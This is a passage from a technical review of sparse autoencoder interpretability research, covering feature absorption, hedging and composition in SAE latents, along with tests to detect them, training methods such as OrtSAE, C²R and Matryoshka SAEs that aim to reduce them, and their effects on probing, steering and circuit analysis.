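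This substitute is less reliable than a probe. The main "starts with S" latent had a similarity of only about 0.6 with the probe, so its decoder also contains other components that could cause an effect. The result also can't show that the shared part is a single feature, since two related features with overlapping directions could have the same effect on the model's output.

### Several peaks in a latent's activations

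A histogram of how strongly one latent fires can reveal that it mixes features, even without looking at any other latent. *Broken Latents* gives evidence from a tied SAE with only five latents, trained on data with 20 perpendicular features whose strengths fell from 20 for feature 0 to 1 for feature 19. When the features were independent, the SAE learned features 4 to 8 correctly. The researchers then made feature 12 present whenever feature 5 or feature 7 was. The latents for features 5 and 7 each took on some of feature 12 and a negative amount of each other, and their histograms showed four peaks where a correct latent had one.

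An added calculation shows how four peaks arise. Suppose the latent for feature 7 has the direction $f_7 + 0.4 f_{12} - 0.08 f_5$. These coefficients are invented, and the activations below are calculated without scaling the direction to length 1. Features 5, 7 and 12 have strengths of 15, 13 and 8.

| Features present | Activation |
|---|---|
| 7 and 12 | $13 + 3.2 = 16.2$ |
| 5, 7 and 12 | $13 + 3.2 - 1.2 = 15.0$ |
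| 12 | $3.2$ |
| 5 and 12 | $3.2 - 1.2 = 2.0$ |

The two weak peaks are inputs without feature 7, on which the latent shouldn't fire at all.

In an ordinary SAE, only partial absorption would show up this way, because the main latent then has a second, weaker level when the child feature is present. Under full absorption, the main latent is either at its normal strength or off.

A histogram takes little compute, but chanind and Till had trouble applying the idea to language models. They suspected that the peaks overlap there and weren't sure that the strongest peak always belongs to the feature one wants. A latent can also have several peaks without being distorted. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Learn Graded Latents for Relational Composition*, a 2026 paper, studies a small transformer that represents the order of two items through the relative strengths of their features. SAEs trained on it learned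 latents whose activation values, not just whether they fire, correspond to different orderings. Similarly, two latents in Gemma-2-2B's number-word cluster vary in strength with the size of the number.

The next step is to read texts from each peak separately. If the texts in the weak peak express a different concept, the latent is a mixture. If they express the same concept in a weaker or different form, the latent may be graded. If the concept is the same but one other latent fires on every text in the weak peak, partial absorption is more likely.

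### Average overlap between decoder directions

For a whole SAE, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso propose the average absolute cosine similarity between decoder directions. With $h$ latents and decoder directions $d_i$, it is

$$c_{\text{dec}} = \frac{2}{h(h-1)} \sum_{i<j} |\cos(d_i, d_j)| .$$

If many latents mix in the same features, they should point in more similar directions, which raises $c_{\text{dec}}$. Taking the absolute value keeps positive and negative overlaps from cancelling. In the 50-feature toy model, $c_{\text{dec}}$ was lowest at the true L0 of 11. It was still roughly lowest there when the features were embedded in 40 dimensions, which made them all overlap slightly. With only 25 latents, the minimum moved to about 7.6, the L0 at which those latents were cleanest.

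They also prove that mixing raises the measure in a simple case. If latents for perpendicular features each contain an amount $\gamma$ of one shared feature, every pair has a similarity of $\gamma^2$ instead of zero, or about 0.06 when $\gamma = 0.25$. By comparison, random directions in Gemma-2-2B's 2,304 dimensions have an average absolute similarity of about 0.017. The researchers expect mixing to usually outweigh this background, but when $\gamma = 0.1$ it adds only 0.01, so weak mixing could be hard to detect.

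In language models, the curve rises sharply once L0 is too low, and the bend just before the rise was more informative than the exact minimum. In layer 5 of Gemma-2-2B and layer 7 of Llama-3.2-1B, the bend coincided with the peak in sparse probing performance, at an L0 of about 200. The minimum was clear in the Llama layer but nearly flat in the Gemma layer. In layer 12 of Gemma, the minimum was at about 200 for BatchTopK SAEs and 250 to 300 for JumpReLU SAEs. The curve matched the probing results less closely at high L0.

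$c_{\text{dec}}$ is easy to compute, but a single value means little without a curve to compare it with. For layers 5 and 7, each point on the curve required training three SAEs on 500 million tokens each. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso think the measure is most useful for models of biology or chemistry, where labelled tests may not exist. They also tried adjusting L0 during training to minimise $c_{\text{dec}}$, which worked in toy models but needed a lot of tuning on language models.

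Hedging, absorption and composition all make decoders overlap, as would features that really do point in similar directions, so a high value doesn't identify the distortion. If the pairs with the greatest decoder overlap also have positively overlapping encoders, hedging is more likely. If their encoders point in opposite directions, absorption is more likely. An SAE with 32,768 latents has about 537 million pairs, so the average can't show whether a particular latent is distorted.

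A low value can also be misleading. The two mixed latents in *Broken Latents* were perpendicular because their negative components cancelled the overlap from feature 12. If each contains an amount $a$ of feature 12 and $-b$ of the other's main feature, their dot product is $a^2 - 2b$, which is zero when $b = a^2/2$. With $a = 0.4$, $b$ only needs to be 0.08. The histogram example uses these values, and $c_{\text{dec}}$ would give that pair a perfect score.

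Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also project training activations onto the decoder directions. A correct latent's direction should be largely unrelated to most inputs, so the projections should cluster tightly around zero. Mixing features in a latent should widen the cluster. In layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, the cluster was wide at an L0 of 10 and of 2,000, and much narrower at 200. It was narrower still at 750, but a second group of strong projections appeared, which a single average could easily hide.

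### Adding latents to a trained SAE

A hedged latent's encoder and decoder agree, so the most direct test is to give the SAE more latents and see whether the old ones lose something. In the hedging paper, Chanin and colleagues turn the results of the experiment described earlier, which added 64 latents, into a number called the hedging degree. They train the original SAE on 250 million tokens, and the versions with and without the new latents on another 250 million each. Let $\delta_i$ be the difference between the two versions' decoder directions for old latent $i$, and $L$ the number of old latents. The hedging degree is

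$$h = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{i=1}^{L}\Big(\lVert P_{\text{new}}\,\delta_i\rVert - \lVert P_{\text{rand}}\,\delta_i\rVert\Big),$$

where $P_{\text{new}}$ keeps only the part of a vector that lies in the space spanned by the 64 new decoder directions, and $P_{\text{rand}}$ does the same for 64 random directions. The second term is needed because any change overlaps somewhat with any 64 directions. In 2,304 dimensions, a random change would have about $\sqrt{64/2304}$, or a sixth, of its length in that space.

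The hedging degree fell with width, and the choice of layer had little effect overall. The hedging degree also grew with the number of added latents, up to about 250. It would eventually have to fall back to zero, since 2,304 independent directions span the whole space and both terms would then be equal. Results are therefore comparable only for the same number of added latents and the same activation size.

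The random baseline may also be too lenient. Activations vary much more in some directions than in others, and trained latents tend to lie in the high-variance directions. Ordinary differences between two training runs probably lie there too, so even without hedging they would overlap more with trained latents than with random directions. Projecting the changes onto 64 randomly chosen old latents as well would show how much of the result this overlap explains.

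The hedging degree discards the sign of the change, which is useful when examining a single latent. A latent that had mixed in a positively correlated feature should lose some of that feature's direction, as the "rel" latent did when the SAE gained a latent for stylesheets. Splitting could cause the same loss. One can then check, on inputs where the old latent fires and the new one doesn't, whether removing the new latent's direction from the old decoder improves the reconstruction. If it does, the old latent was adding a component that wasn't in the activations, whether the cause is called hedging or splitting.

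This test takes the most compute for a single SAE, because it doubles the training and requires a control. It also requires the original training set-up, which users of a public SAE may not be able to reproduce exactly.

### An order of tests for one latent

Before relying on a latent, it makes sense to start with tests that need no training and to use each result to narrow the search for the next. Average decoder overlap helps choose between SAEs rather than assess a single latent, so it is not part of this sequence.

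1. **Look for misses.** Have a language model write new texts like the ones on which the latent fires, as Tian and colleagues did, and collect those on which it stays off. Plot its activations at the same time. People should read the misses, because some of the new texts may not contain the concept.
2. **List the latents that fire on the misses.** Keep those whose decoder overlaps with the suspicious latent's more than random directions would. An encoder that points the other way strengthens the case. For a weak peak in the histogram, do the same with the texts in that peak.
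3. **Count joint firings.** Use enough text that at least ten would be expected by chance. A count near zero fits full absorption or composition. If the two latents do fire together, check whether the suspicious one is consistently weaker on those tokens, which would suggest partial absorption.
4. **Look for the leftover direction on its own.** If it often occurs without the main direction, the other latent is probably composed. If it almost never does, absorption is more likely.
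5. **Ablate the shared part.** If the model's output doesn't change, the overlap may be accidental, or later layers may not use it at this position. The first-letter ablations stopped working in late layers for the second reason, so a null result there doesn't rule out absorption.
6. **Add latents and train further.** This is worth the cost mainly when the latent fires on inputs that don't fit its label, or has an unexplained weak peak, and no other latent in the SAE accounts for it. A feature without a latent of its own can't appear in any of the earlier comparisons.

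## Training methods meant to reduce absorption and composition

Composition and absorption both lower the usual training loss, so training for longer on the same loss won't remove them. Researchers have instead added penalties, restricted the weights, or required some latents to reconstruct the input without the others.

### Penalising overlap between decoder directions

Composed and absorbing latents share components with other latents, so their decoder directions overlap. In *Do sparse autoencoders find “true features”?*, Till proposed adding the absolute cosine similarities between all pairs of decoder directions to the loss. A composed latent would still make the SAE sparser, but its overlap with the latents for its parts would increase the loss. He applied the penalty only to the decoder, because the encoder must be able to cancel interference between features.

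In the first trial, which a commenter ran on a one-layer model, reconstruction got only slightly worse. The penalty combined the average similarity between latents, the average similarity between a latent and its nearest neighbour, and the largest similarity in the SAE. After training, the similarities had peaks at about 0.05 and 0.3. The commenter guessed that 0.05 was as far apart as 8,192 directions can get in 512 dimensions. That is about right, since by the Welch bound at least one pair must have an absolute similarity of 0.043 or more. Nobody in the thread explained the peak at 0.3, and the trial did not measure absorption.

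An SAE with 65,536 latents has about 2.1 billion pairs, which makes the full penalty expensive. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2025), in *OrtSAE*, reduced the cost by randomly dividing the latents into $K$ chunks at each step and comparing only latents in the same chunk. Their penalty is

$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{1}{|C_k|}\sum_{i\in C_k}\Big(\max_{j\in C_k,\ j\neq i}\cos(d_i,d_j)\Big)^2,$$

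where $C_k$ is a chunk and $d_i$ is the decoder direction of latent $i$. Each latent is therefore penalized only for its closest neighbour in the chunk. With eight chunks, any two latents share a chunk about one time in eight, so every pair meets many times during training. Korznikov and colleagues also tried computing the penalty only every fifth step, at five times the weight. Training then took 361 minutes, against 325 for an ordinary BatchTopK SAE.

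In the two-feature model of absorption, a penalty on the squared similarity always leaves some absorption, however large its coefficient. A small amount of absorption $\delta$ lowers the L1 term by about $\lambda p_{11}\delta$ and creates an overlap of about $\delta$. (This calculation is in neither source.) A penalty of $\gamma$ times the overlap, as in Till's proposal, outweighs that reduction at every $\delta$ once $\gamma$ exceeds $\lambda p_{11}$. If the overlap is squared, the penalty is only about $\gamma\delta^2$, which is smaller than the reduction when $\delta$ is small.

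Korznikov and colleagues tested OrtSAE on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, with 65,536 latents and BatchTopK sparsity. At an L0 of 70, its absorption score was 0.17 (65%) lower than that of a plain BatchTopK SAE, and its reconstruction was only slightly worse. A meta-SAE explained 6 percentage points less of the variance in OrtSAE's decoder directions than in the BatchTopK SAE's, which they interpret as less composition. In one example, a BatchTopK latent that fired only on "Queen" had a direction close to a sum of two OrtSAE latents, one for "Queen" and one for royal titles in general.

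It isn't clear why the penalty reduces absorption this much. The latent that absorbed "starts with S" on "short" had a squared similarity of only 0.014 with the probe direction (0.12 before squaring), compared with 0.5 for the absorbing latent in the toy model. Under scoring rules that require other latents to carry a minimum share of the letter, a token also counts as unabsorbed if no latent carries the letter. A penalty could therefore lower the absorption score by removing the letter from the "short" latent without making the main latent fire. Measuring the recall of the letter latents would show whether this happens.

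### Weighting the penalty by activation

The method in *C²R* (short for cross-sample consistency regularization) multiplies the overlap by a measure of how active the two latents are. If $j$ is the nearest neighbour of latent $i$, and $\rho_{ij}$ is their decoder similarity with negative values set to zero, the penalty is

$$\frac{1}{h}\sum_{i=1}^{h}\rho_{ij}^2\,\big(\lVert a_i\rVert_2+\lVert a_j\rVert_2\big),$$

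where $h$ is the number of latents and $a_i$ lists latent $i$'s activations on all the inputs in a batch. The paper argues that L1 and TopK favour absorption because they apply to each input separately, while a norm taken across inputs favours keeping a feature in one latent.

At the toy model's rates, minimising the sum of norms discourages full absorption but favours partial absorption. Out of 100 inputs, 20 contain the parent alone and 5 contain both parent and child, all at strength 1. The correct latents have norms of $\sqrt{25}$ and $\sqrt{5}$, which add up to 7.24. Under full absorption, the norms are $\sqrt{20}$ and $\sqrt{10}$, and the total rises to 7.63. Under partial absorption with $\delta = 1/3$, the total is 7.07, lower than for the correct latents.

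The paper derives a condition for this. The sum of norms discourages further absorption only when

$$\delta \geq \frac{1}{\sqrt{A/B}+1},$$

where $A$ is the parent's total squared strength on inputs without the child, and $B$ is the child's total squared strength. In the toy model, $A/B = 4$ and the threshold is one third. In trained SAEs on Gemma-2-2B, the median ratio was about 82, which gives a threshold of about 0.1, and 88% of 4,555 absorption pairs met the condition. Below the threshold, only the factor $\rho_{ij}^2$ favours the correct latents, because it is zero when their directions are perpendicular. Near the correct solution, the method is essentially another orthogonality penalty.

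This penalty can be added to several SAE designs. On layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, at an L0 of 100, it lowered the absorption score of a TopK SAE from 0.268 to 0.075. It lowered an OrtSAE's score much less, from 0.061 to 0.052, as one would expect if the two penalties do much the same thing. Like OrtSAE, it compares latents in chunks at every fifth step, and its reported extra training time is slightly more than OrtSAE's.

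### When the model's own features overlap

A penalty on overlap assumes that the model's features are nearly perpendicular. Take the earlier example of "country", with direction $f_1 = (1, 0)$, and "starts with C", with direction $f_2 = (0.6, 0.8)$. If a strong penalty forces the decoder directions to be $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$, the SAE has to reconstruct "starts with C" as

$$f_2 = 0.6\,(1,0) + 0.8\,(0,1).$$

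The "country" latent now fires on every word that starts with C, and it takes two active latents to represent a single feature. The reconstruction is still exact, so reconstruction error doesn't reveal the mistake. Correct latents for overlapping features can have the same weights as an absorbed pair, so no penalty on weights alone can remove the absorbed pair and keep the correct latents.

Till had already warned that too strong a penalty would hide features that really are aligned, while too weak a penalty would still allow combinations. He suggested penalizing close alignment much more than slight alignment, which squaring does to some extent. The penalties have so far harmed reconstruction only slightly, but this is only weak evidence that features are nearly perpendicular, because researchers can choose a penalty weight that limits the harm. For example, *C²R* uses the largest weight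 that left reconstruction intact. Doubling that weight lowered absorption further, from 0.059 to 0.043, but made the model's predictions noticeably less accurate.

Some concepts can't have perpendicular directions. If the seven weekdays form a ring in a plane, as Dalili and Mahdavi's argument about such families suggests, neighbouring days have a cosine similarity of 0.62 even when the days are evenly spaced. An overlap penalty would push the weekday latents away from the directions that the model uses. Dalili and Mahdavi's subspace-aware SAEs are designed for concepts that span several dimensions.

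The penalty in *Superposition Without Interference?* (2026) sums the squared dot products of all pairs of directions, not just nearest neighbours. With 65,536 directions in 2,304 dimensions, the root-mean-square similarity can't go below 0.0205, and random directions already have 0.0208. Spreading out random directions would therefore lower such a penalty only slightly, so it acts mainly on clusters.

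Perpendicular decoders can also be wrong, as with the two mixed latents in *Broken Latents*. Another possible drawback is that more latents go unused. In *C²R*'s experiments, 4.6% of an OrtSAE's latents never fired, compared with 0.06% for BatchTopK and 0.9% for C²R.

### Tied encoder and decoder weights

The absorption solution that Chanin and colleagues found needs a main latent whose encoder and decoder directions differ, and in a tied SAE they can't. If the main latent's direction is $f_p$, its input before the bias is

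$$f_p\cdot f_p = 1 \qquad\text{and}\qquad f_p\cdot(f_p+f_c) = 1$$

for the parent alone and for parent and child together. No bias or threshold can switch the latent on for one and off for the other. Adding a negative amount of the child to the direction would separate them, but the latent would then also write that negative amount whenever the parent appears alone. With perpendicular features and a small L1 penalty, separate latents for parent and child are the better solution.

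This protection disappears in a TopK SAE if the limit is too low, as another added calculation shows. Let one latent point along $f_p$ and a second along $(f_p+f_c)/\sqrt{2}$, and allow only one to fire. When only the parent feature is present, their activations are 1 and 0.71, so TopK keeps the parent's latent. When both features are present, the activations are 1 and 1.41, so TopK keeps the second latent. The reconstruction is exact, and absorption is complete. Competition between the latents switches off the parent's latent without its encoder needing to do so.

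Tying the weights also prevents the encoder from cancelling interference. As in the first worked example, the "starts with C" latent would then fire on "Peru". Biases can suppress small overlaps like this, but they also weaken the latent where it should fire. The loss calculation by Chanin and colleagues was for a tied SAE, so tied weights don't prevent hedging either.

### Matryoshka SAEs

Bussmann and colleagues changed the reconstruction term instead. Their Matryoshka SAE, named after Russian nesting dolls, contains smaller SAEs that each have to reconstruct the input on their own. In their main experiments, the first 2,048 latents form the innermost level. The next levels consist of the first 6,144, 14,336 and 30,720 latents, and the last contains all 65,536. The loss is

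$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{m\in M}\lVert x-\hat{x}_m\rVert_2^2 + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{aux}},$$

where $M$ is the set of level sizes, $\hat{x}_m$ is the reconstruction from the first $m$ latents, and $\mathcal{L}_{\text{aux}}$ is a standard term that keeps latents from going permanently silent. BatchTopK provides the sparsity.

Suppose the parent's latent is in the inner level and the child's latent is only in the outer one. When both features are present and the parent's latent fires correctly, the inner level has a squared error of 1 because it can't reconstruct the child. Under full absorption, the parent's latent is off, so nothing in the inner level fires and the error is 2. Absorption therefore adds 1 to the error each time the pair occurs, while reducing the L1 penalty by at most $\lambda$. Partial absorption, which lowers the parent latent's activation by $\delta$, adds $\delta^2$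 to the error and reduces the penalty by $\lambda\delta$, so the loss is lowest at $\delta = \lambda/2$. With $\lambda = 0.1$ that is 0.05, whereas in an ordinary SAE $\delta$ reaches 1.

The nested losses protect against absorption only if the parent's latent is in an earlier level than the child's. The training data doesn't label which features are parents, but a parent is always at least as common as its child, so a latent for the parent usually reduces the inner levels' error more than one for the child. The inner levels also discourage composition, since a small set of latents can't cover many combinations.

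Bussmann and colleagues first tested Matryoshka SAEs on synthetic data with a tree of features in 20 dimensions. The parent latents stopped firing in an ordinary SAE when child features were present, but kept firing in a Matryoshka SAE, whose decoder directions matched the true features with small errors. The comparison wasn't quite even, because only the Matryoshka SAE had a sparsity control that targeted the true L0.

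They then trained SAEs on a small language model that writes children's stories. In an SAE with 300 latents, one latent fired on words for females, including names such as "Lily" and "Sue". In an SAE with 1,000 latents, the closest match no longer fired on "Lily", which had its own latent. A Matryoshka SAE with 25,000 latents had a separate latent for each of the two names, and its latent for female names still fired on both.

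The largest reported improvement was on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. At an L0 of 40 with 65,536 latents, the Matryoshka SAE had an absorption score of 0.05, compared with 0.49 for a BatchTopK SAE. It needed one latent per letter on average, compared with three for the BatchTopK SAE. The Matryoshka SAE explained 70% of the variance in the activations, and the BatchTopK SAE explained 72%. In a separate comparison of SAEs with 36,864 latents, a meta-SAE explained 42% of the variance in the Matryoshka SAE's decoder directions and 55% in the BatchTopK SAE's.

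Training with five levels took about 50% longer in these experiments. Korznikov and colleagues repeat that figure in their text, but their timing table shows a 15% increase. The overhead probably depends on the implementation as well as the number of levels.

### Hedging in the inner levels

Chanin and colleagues argue that Matryoshka SAEs reduce absorption but increase hedging, because their inner levels are very narrow SAEs. The innermost level used by Bussmann and colleagues is within the range of widths that hedged most in the earlier tests on Gemma-2-2B. Chanin and colleagues propose giving each level's loss its own weight. They report that tuning these weights gives cleaner latents but doesn't eliminate either problem.

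The two-feature model shows why no weight removes both. (The following calculation is not from the paper.) Give the inner level's loss a weight $\beta$ and the full SAE's loss a weight of 1. Suppose the parent's latent writes the parent plus an amount $q$ of the child. In the inner level, this helps when both features are present and hurts when the parent is alone. In the full SAE, the child's latent can supply whatever is missing, but nothing can remove the excess when the parent is alone. The total error is therefore

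$$\beta\big[p_{10}q^2 + p_{11}(1-q)^2\big] + p_{10}q^2,$$

and the best amount is

$$q = \frac{\beta p_{11}}{\beta(p_{10}+p_{11})+p_{10}}.$$

Treated separately, absorption settles at $\delta = \lambda/(2\beta)$. With the toy model's rates ($p_{10} = 0.20$, $p_{11} = 0.05$) and $\lambda = 0.1$, the results are:

| Weight of the inner loss, $\beta$ | Child mixed into the parent's latent, $q$ | Absorption, $\delta$ |
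|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.20 |
| 1 | 0.11 | 0.05 |
| 4 | 0.17 | 0.01 |

As $\beta$ grows, $q$ approaches 0.2, the value for a narrow SAE trained alone.

Bussmann and colleagues ran two experiments that fit this trade-off, although they didn't measure hedging in either. In the first, they weighted each level by the number of latents it adds, which reduces the influence of the inner levels. The model then predicted about as well from the reconstructions as it did with a BatchTopK SAE, but absorption and the removal of spurious correlations (a task described below) were both worse than with equal weights.

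In the other experiment, they blocked the outer levels' losses from changing the inner latents, so each group of latents learned only from its own level. This corresponds to a very large $\beta$. Absorption decreased at low L0, but reconstruction, sparse probing and the removal of spurious correlations all got worse, as expected if the inner latents hedged more. They kept equal weights. The training runs were short, at 200 million tokens, so the best weights for a longer run may differ.

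### Explicit hierarchies

Matryoshka training puts latents in levels but doesn't record which child belongs to which parent. *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures* (2025) builds a hierarchy into the SAE, with top-level latents that also act as routers to lower-level ones. Its loss includes the term

$$\beta\,\lVert x-\hat{x}^{\text{high}}\rVert_2^2,$$

where $\hat{x}^{\text{high}}$ is the reconstruction from the top level alone. As in a Matryoshka SAE, this gives the general latents a reason to represent something useful without the specific ones. If a lower-level latent can fire only when its parent's latent does, the child can't replace its own parent, so that form of absorption is impossible.

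However, many concepts have more than one parent. For example, "short" is both a word that starts with S and an adjective. If the SAE places the latent for "short" under "adjective", that latent can still absorb "starts with S". Bussmann and colleagues found latents that matched several parents when they drew trees linking latents in narrow and wide SAEs. They assigned each of these latents to its closest parent only to simplify the drawing, but training an SAE with a strict tree would require giving each latent a single parent.

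The hierarchical design also has a penalty that pushes each latent's encoder to be perpendicular to the decoders of the others. This may sound like a defence against absorption, but the absorbed weights already satisfy it. With the main latent's encoder $e_p = f_p-\delta f_c$ and the absorbing latent's decoder $d_c = f_c+\delta f_p$,

$$e_p\cdot d_c = \delta-\delta = 0$$

for any $\delta$. The other combination, $f_c\cdot f_p$, is also zero. Any protection against absorption has to come from the hierarchy and the top-level loss.

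### Scores at matched settings

Absorption scores depend strongly on L0, so comparing scores from different papers can be misleading. BatchTopK SAEs with 65,536 latents on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B scored 0.49 at an L0 of 40 in Bussmann and colleagues' tests and 0.19 at an L0 of 100 in *C²R*, though the training data also differed.

In the following comparison from *C²R*, all the autoencoders use the same training data, layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, 65,536 latents and an L0 of 100. The absorption scores are averages over five training runs, with 95% confidence intervals. Decoder overlap is the average similarity between each latent and its nearest neighbour. The prediction score is 1 if replacing activations with reconstructions leaves the model's predictions intact, and 0 if it does as much damage as setting the activations to zero.

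| SAE | Absorption | Decoder overlap | Prediction score |
|---|---|---|---|
| BatchTopK | 0.191 ± 0.024 | 0.333 | 0.9621 |
| OrtSAE | 0.082 ± 0.020 | 0.104 | 0.9615 |
| C²R | 0.066 ± 0.019 | 0.099 | 0.9628 |
| Matryoshka | 0.036 ± 0.007 | 0.187 | 0.9597 |

All three methods clearly reduce absorption. The intervals for OrtSAE and C²R overlap, so the data don't establish a difference between them. Matryoshka's absorption score is lower than C²R's, although the paper describes C²R's as the best. Elsewhere the paper sets Matryoshka SAEs aside because they reconstruct less well, but here the difference from BatchTopK is only 0.0024. Each SAE needed between 1.04 and 1.10 latents per letter, so the differences in splitting were too small to rank the methods at this L0.

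C²R and OrtSAE have the least decoder overlap, but both penalize it during training. Bussmann and colleagues, *Tree SAE* and *C²R* all use this overlap to measure composition. When a method penalizes overlap, a low value mainly shows that the penalty worked and is weak evidence that the latents have become more atomic.

Korznikov and colleagues provide another matched comparison, on layer 20 of two models, with 65,536 latents and an L0 of 70:

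| Model | SAE | Absorption | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | BatchTopK | 0.220 | 84.3% |
| | OrtSAE | 0.095 | 83.6% |
| | Matryoshka | 0.015 | 81.1% |
| Llama-3-8B | BatchTopK | 0.148 | 76.9% |
| | OrtSAE | 0.070 | 76.2% |
| | Matryoshka | 0.022 | 72.2% |

The order is the same on both models, and Matryoshka SAEs reconstruct activations less accurately than OrtSAEs. The effect on the model's prediction loss depends on L0. Gemma-2-2B had a loss of 2.453 without an SAE. With an SAE on layer 12 at an L0 of 40, the loss was 2.562 for BatchTopK, 2.565 for OrtSAE and 2.579 for Matryoshka. At an L0 of 70, all three losses were between 2.531 and 2.532.

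### Results on other tasks

A lower absorption score is more useful if the latents also work better for something else. Two tests in SAEBench measure whether ablating a few latents removes one concept and leaves others alone. In spurious correlation removal, researchers train a classifier on biased data, such as professions that always go with one gender, then ablate the gender latents and check whether it classifies professions better. In targeted probe perturbation, they ablate the latents for one class and check that only the classifier for that class gets worse. These are the scores from *C²R*, again on layer 12 at an L0 of 100:

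| SAE | Spurious correlation removal | Targeted probe perturbation |
|---|---|---|
| BatchTopK | 0.035 | 0.005 |
| OrtSAE | 0.086 | 0.006 |
| C²R | 0.105 | 0.023 |
| Matryoshka | 0.117 | 0.037 |

The SAEs with less absorption did better on both tests. Korznikov and colleagues found the same order for spurious correlation removal on layer 20 of both models. On Llama-3-8B, BatchTopK scored 0.103, OrtSAE 0.151 and Matryoshka 0.191. Decoder overlap predicts these results less well, since Matryoshka SAEs score highest even though they have nearly twice the overlap of the other two methods.

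SAEs with less absorption aren't always better at removing spurious correlations. In *C²R*, a TopK SAE had more absorption than a BatchTopK SAE but was slightly better at removing them (0.048 against 0.035). The Matryoshka variant with isolated levels reduced absorption at low L0 but did worse on that task. Each method changes several properties of the latents at once, so these comparisons can't show that lower absorption caused the improvement.

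The methods show little or no benefit on other tasks. OrtSAEs matched BatchTopK SAEs on sparse probing, although Bussmann and colleagues found Matryoshka SAEs better than BatchTopK at every L0. BatchTopK, OrtSAE, C²R and Matryoshka SAEs had similar automated interpretability scores. BatchTopK, OrtSAE and Matryoshka SAEs also scored similarly on RAVEL, which tests whether an intervention can change one attribute of an entity, such as a city's country, without changing the others. On a chess-playing model, where researchers can compare latents with the board state, Matryoshka SAEs were no better than older designs at low L0 and slightly worse at high L0.

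## Effects on classification, steering and circuit analysis

Absorption should do the most harm when a latent is used as a detector, because the main latent fails to fire on some inputs where it should, even though its decoder direction stays correct. Hedging changes both the encoder and the decoder, so it can also interfere with steering. In tests, SAEs often perform worse than simpler methods at both detection and steering, but these tests provide much less evidence about why.

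### A detector with gaps

Suppose a moderator wants to flag every mention of a weapon, and an SAE has a latent that fires only on weapon words. A test set of 100,000 tokens contains 1,000 such mentions. (All the numbers in this example are invented.) Each row of the table adds a word whose own latent has absorbed "weapon":

| Absorbed words | Mentions missed | Precision | Recall | F1 | Accuracy |
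|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 100% | 100% | 1.00 | 100% |
| "rifle" (200 mentions) | 200 | 100% | 80% | 0.89 | 99.8% |
| also "pistol" (150) | 350 | 100% | 65% | 0.79 | 99.65% |
| also "grenade" (100) | 450 | 100% | 55% | 0.71 | 99.55% |
| also "sword" (50) | 500 | 100% | 50% | 0.67 | 99.5% |

In every row, the latent's top examples are all weapon words, so the label "weapons" looks right. Accuracy also hardly changes, because 99% of the tokens have nothing to do with weapons.

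The misses are also concentrated in particular words, so the detector can fail badly on new text that uses those words more often. If rifles made up 600 of the 1,000 mentions and the other words kept their proportions, recall in the last row would fall from 50% to 25%. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a survey of 138 studies, Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) warn against treating an inactive latent as a sign that the information is absent.

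Partial absorption is easier to handle because the main latent still fires, but a threshold that screens out weak firings would bring the misses back. Hedging tends to cause false positives instead. A "weapons" latent that has mixed in some of the "war" feature may fire on a text about a peace treaty, and this will happen more often in data where war and weapons appear together less than they did in the SAE's training data.

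### Removing or adding a concept

To steer a model with an SAE, researchers usually set one latent to a chosen value $\alpha$ and keep the SAE's reconstruction error, so that nothing else changes. If latent $i$ has activation $a_i$ and decoder direction $d_i$, the edited activation is

$$x' = x + (\alpha - a_i)\,d_i .$$

As an added illustration, the next table applies this formula to a fully absorbed pair of perpendicular features, parent $f_p$ and child $f_c$, each with strength 1. The absorbing latent's decoder direction is $(f_p + f_c)/\sqrt{2}$.

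| Edit | Input with the parent alone | Input with parent and child |
|---|---|---|
| None | parent 1, child 0 | parent 1, child 1 |
| Main latent set to 0 | parent 0, child 0 | parent 1, child 1 |
| Main latent set to 5 | parent 5, child 0 | parent 6, child 1 |
| Absorbing latent set to 0 | parent 1, child 0 | parent 0, child 0 |
| Absorbing latent set to 5 | parent 4.5, child 3.5 | parent 3.5, child 3.5 |

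Switching off the parent's main latent has no effect when the child is present, because that latent is already off. Someone trying to remove "weapon" from a model this way would leave it in place for rifles. Adding the parent through its main latent works whether or not the child is present, although the result is slightly too strong when it is. Amplifying the absorbing latent adds both the parent and the child.

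That last side effect may be small in a language model, since the "short" latent writes only about an eighth as much along "starts with S" as in other directions. Steering with a hedged latent, however, always adds some of the correlated concept.

### Circuits with extra latents

A circuit is a set of latents, and the connections between them, that accounts for some behaviour of the model. When the model names a word's first letter, the circuit for the answer "S" must include not just a single "starts with S" latent but also, because of absorption, every word-specific latent that has absorbed that feature.

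Circuit analysis can easily miss these extra latents. Ablating the "short" latent changed the correct letter's lead by more than 6 on the word "short". If "short" were one of 200 test words, the average effect would be only about 0.03. A researcher who kept the latents with the largest average effects would discard the "short" latent, and the resulting circuit would fail on that word. Tracing "short" by itself is also misleading, because the main latent doesn't appear at all, which makes it look as if the model handles this word by a separate mechanism. There seems to be no published count of how many latents absorption adds to real circuits.

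Ablation and steering can mislead circuit analysis for other reasons too. Lamsiyah and colleagues point out that a model may have a backup pathway, so removing a feature it uses may change nothing. They also describe an edit that changed a model's answer through a pathway the model had not been using. So a latent that steers the model well may not be part of the mechanism behind its normal behaviour.

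### SAE probes against ordinary probes

*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels et al., 2025) is the largest comparison of SAE probes with other classification methods. It covers 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as whether a headline ran on the front page, and mainly uses layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B. For each task, the SAE probe was a logistic regression on the 16 or 128 latents whose average activation differed most between the two classes. The competing methods, which included logistic regression and small neural networks, used the model's activations directly.

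Kantamneni and colleagues used validation data to choose a method for each task, once with SAE probes among the options and once without, and compared the test scores. Picking the best of many SAE probes by test score would have overstated their performance. With up to 1,024 training examples and balanced classes, they selected an SAE probe on 14 of the 113 tasks, and including SAE probes as an option slightly lowered the average test score.

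They had expected SAEs to help more when the data were poor, but SAE probes brought no average improvement at any setting tested, including as few as 2 training examples and class shares from 5% to 95%. In a direct comparison with up to half the labels flipped, logistic regression did better than SAE probes on average. It also did better across eight tasks in which the test texts differed from the training texts, for example by being in another language.

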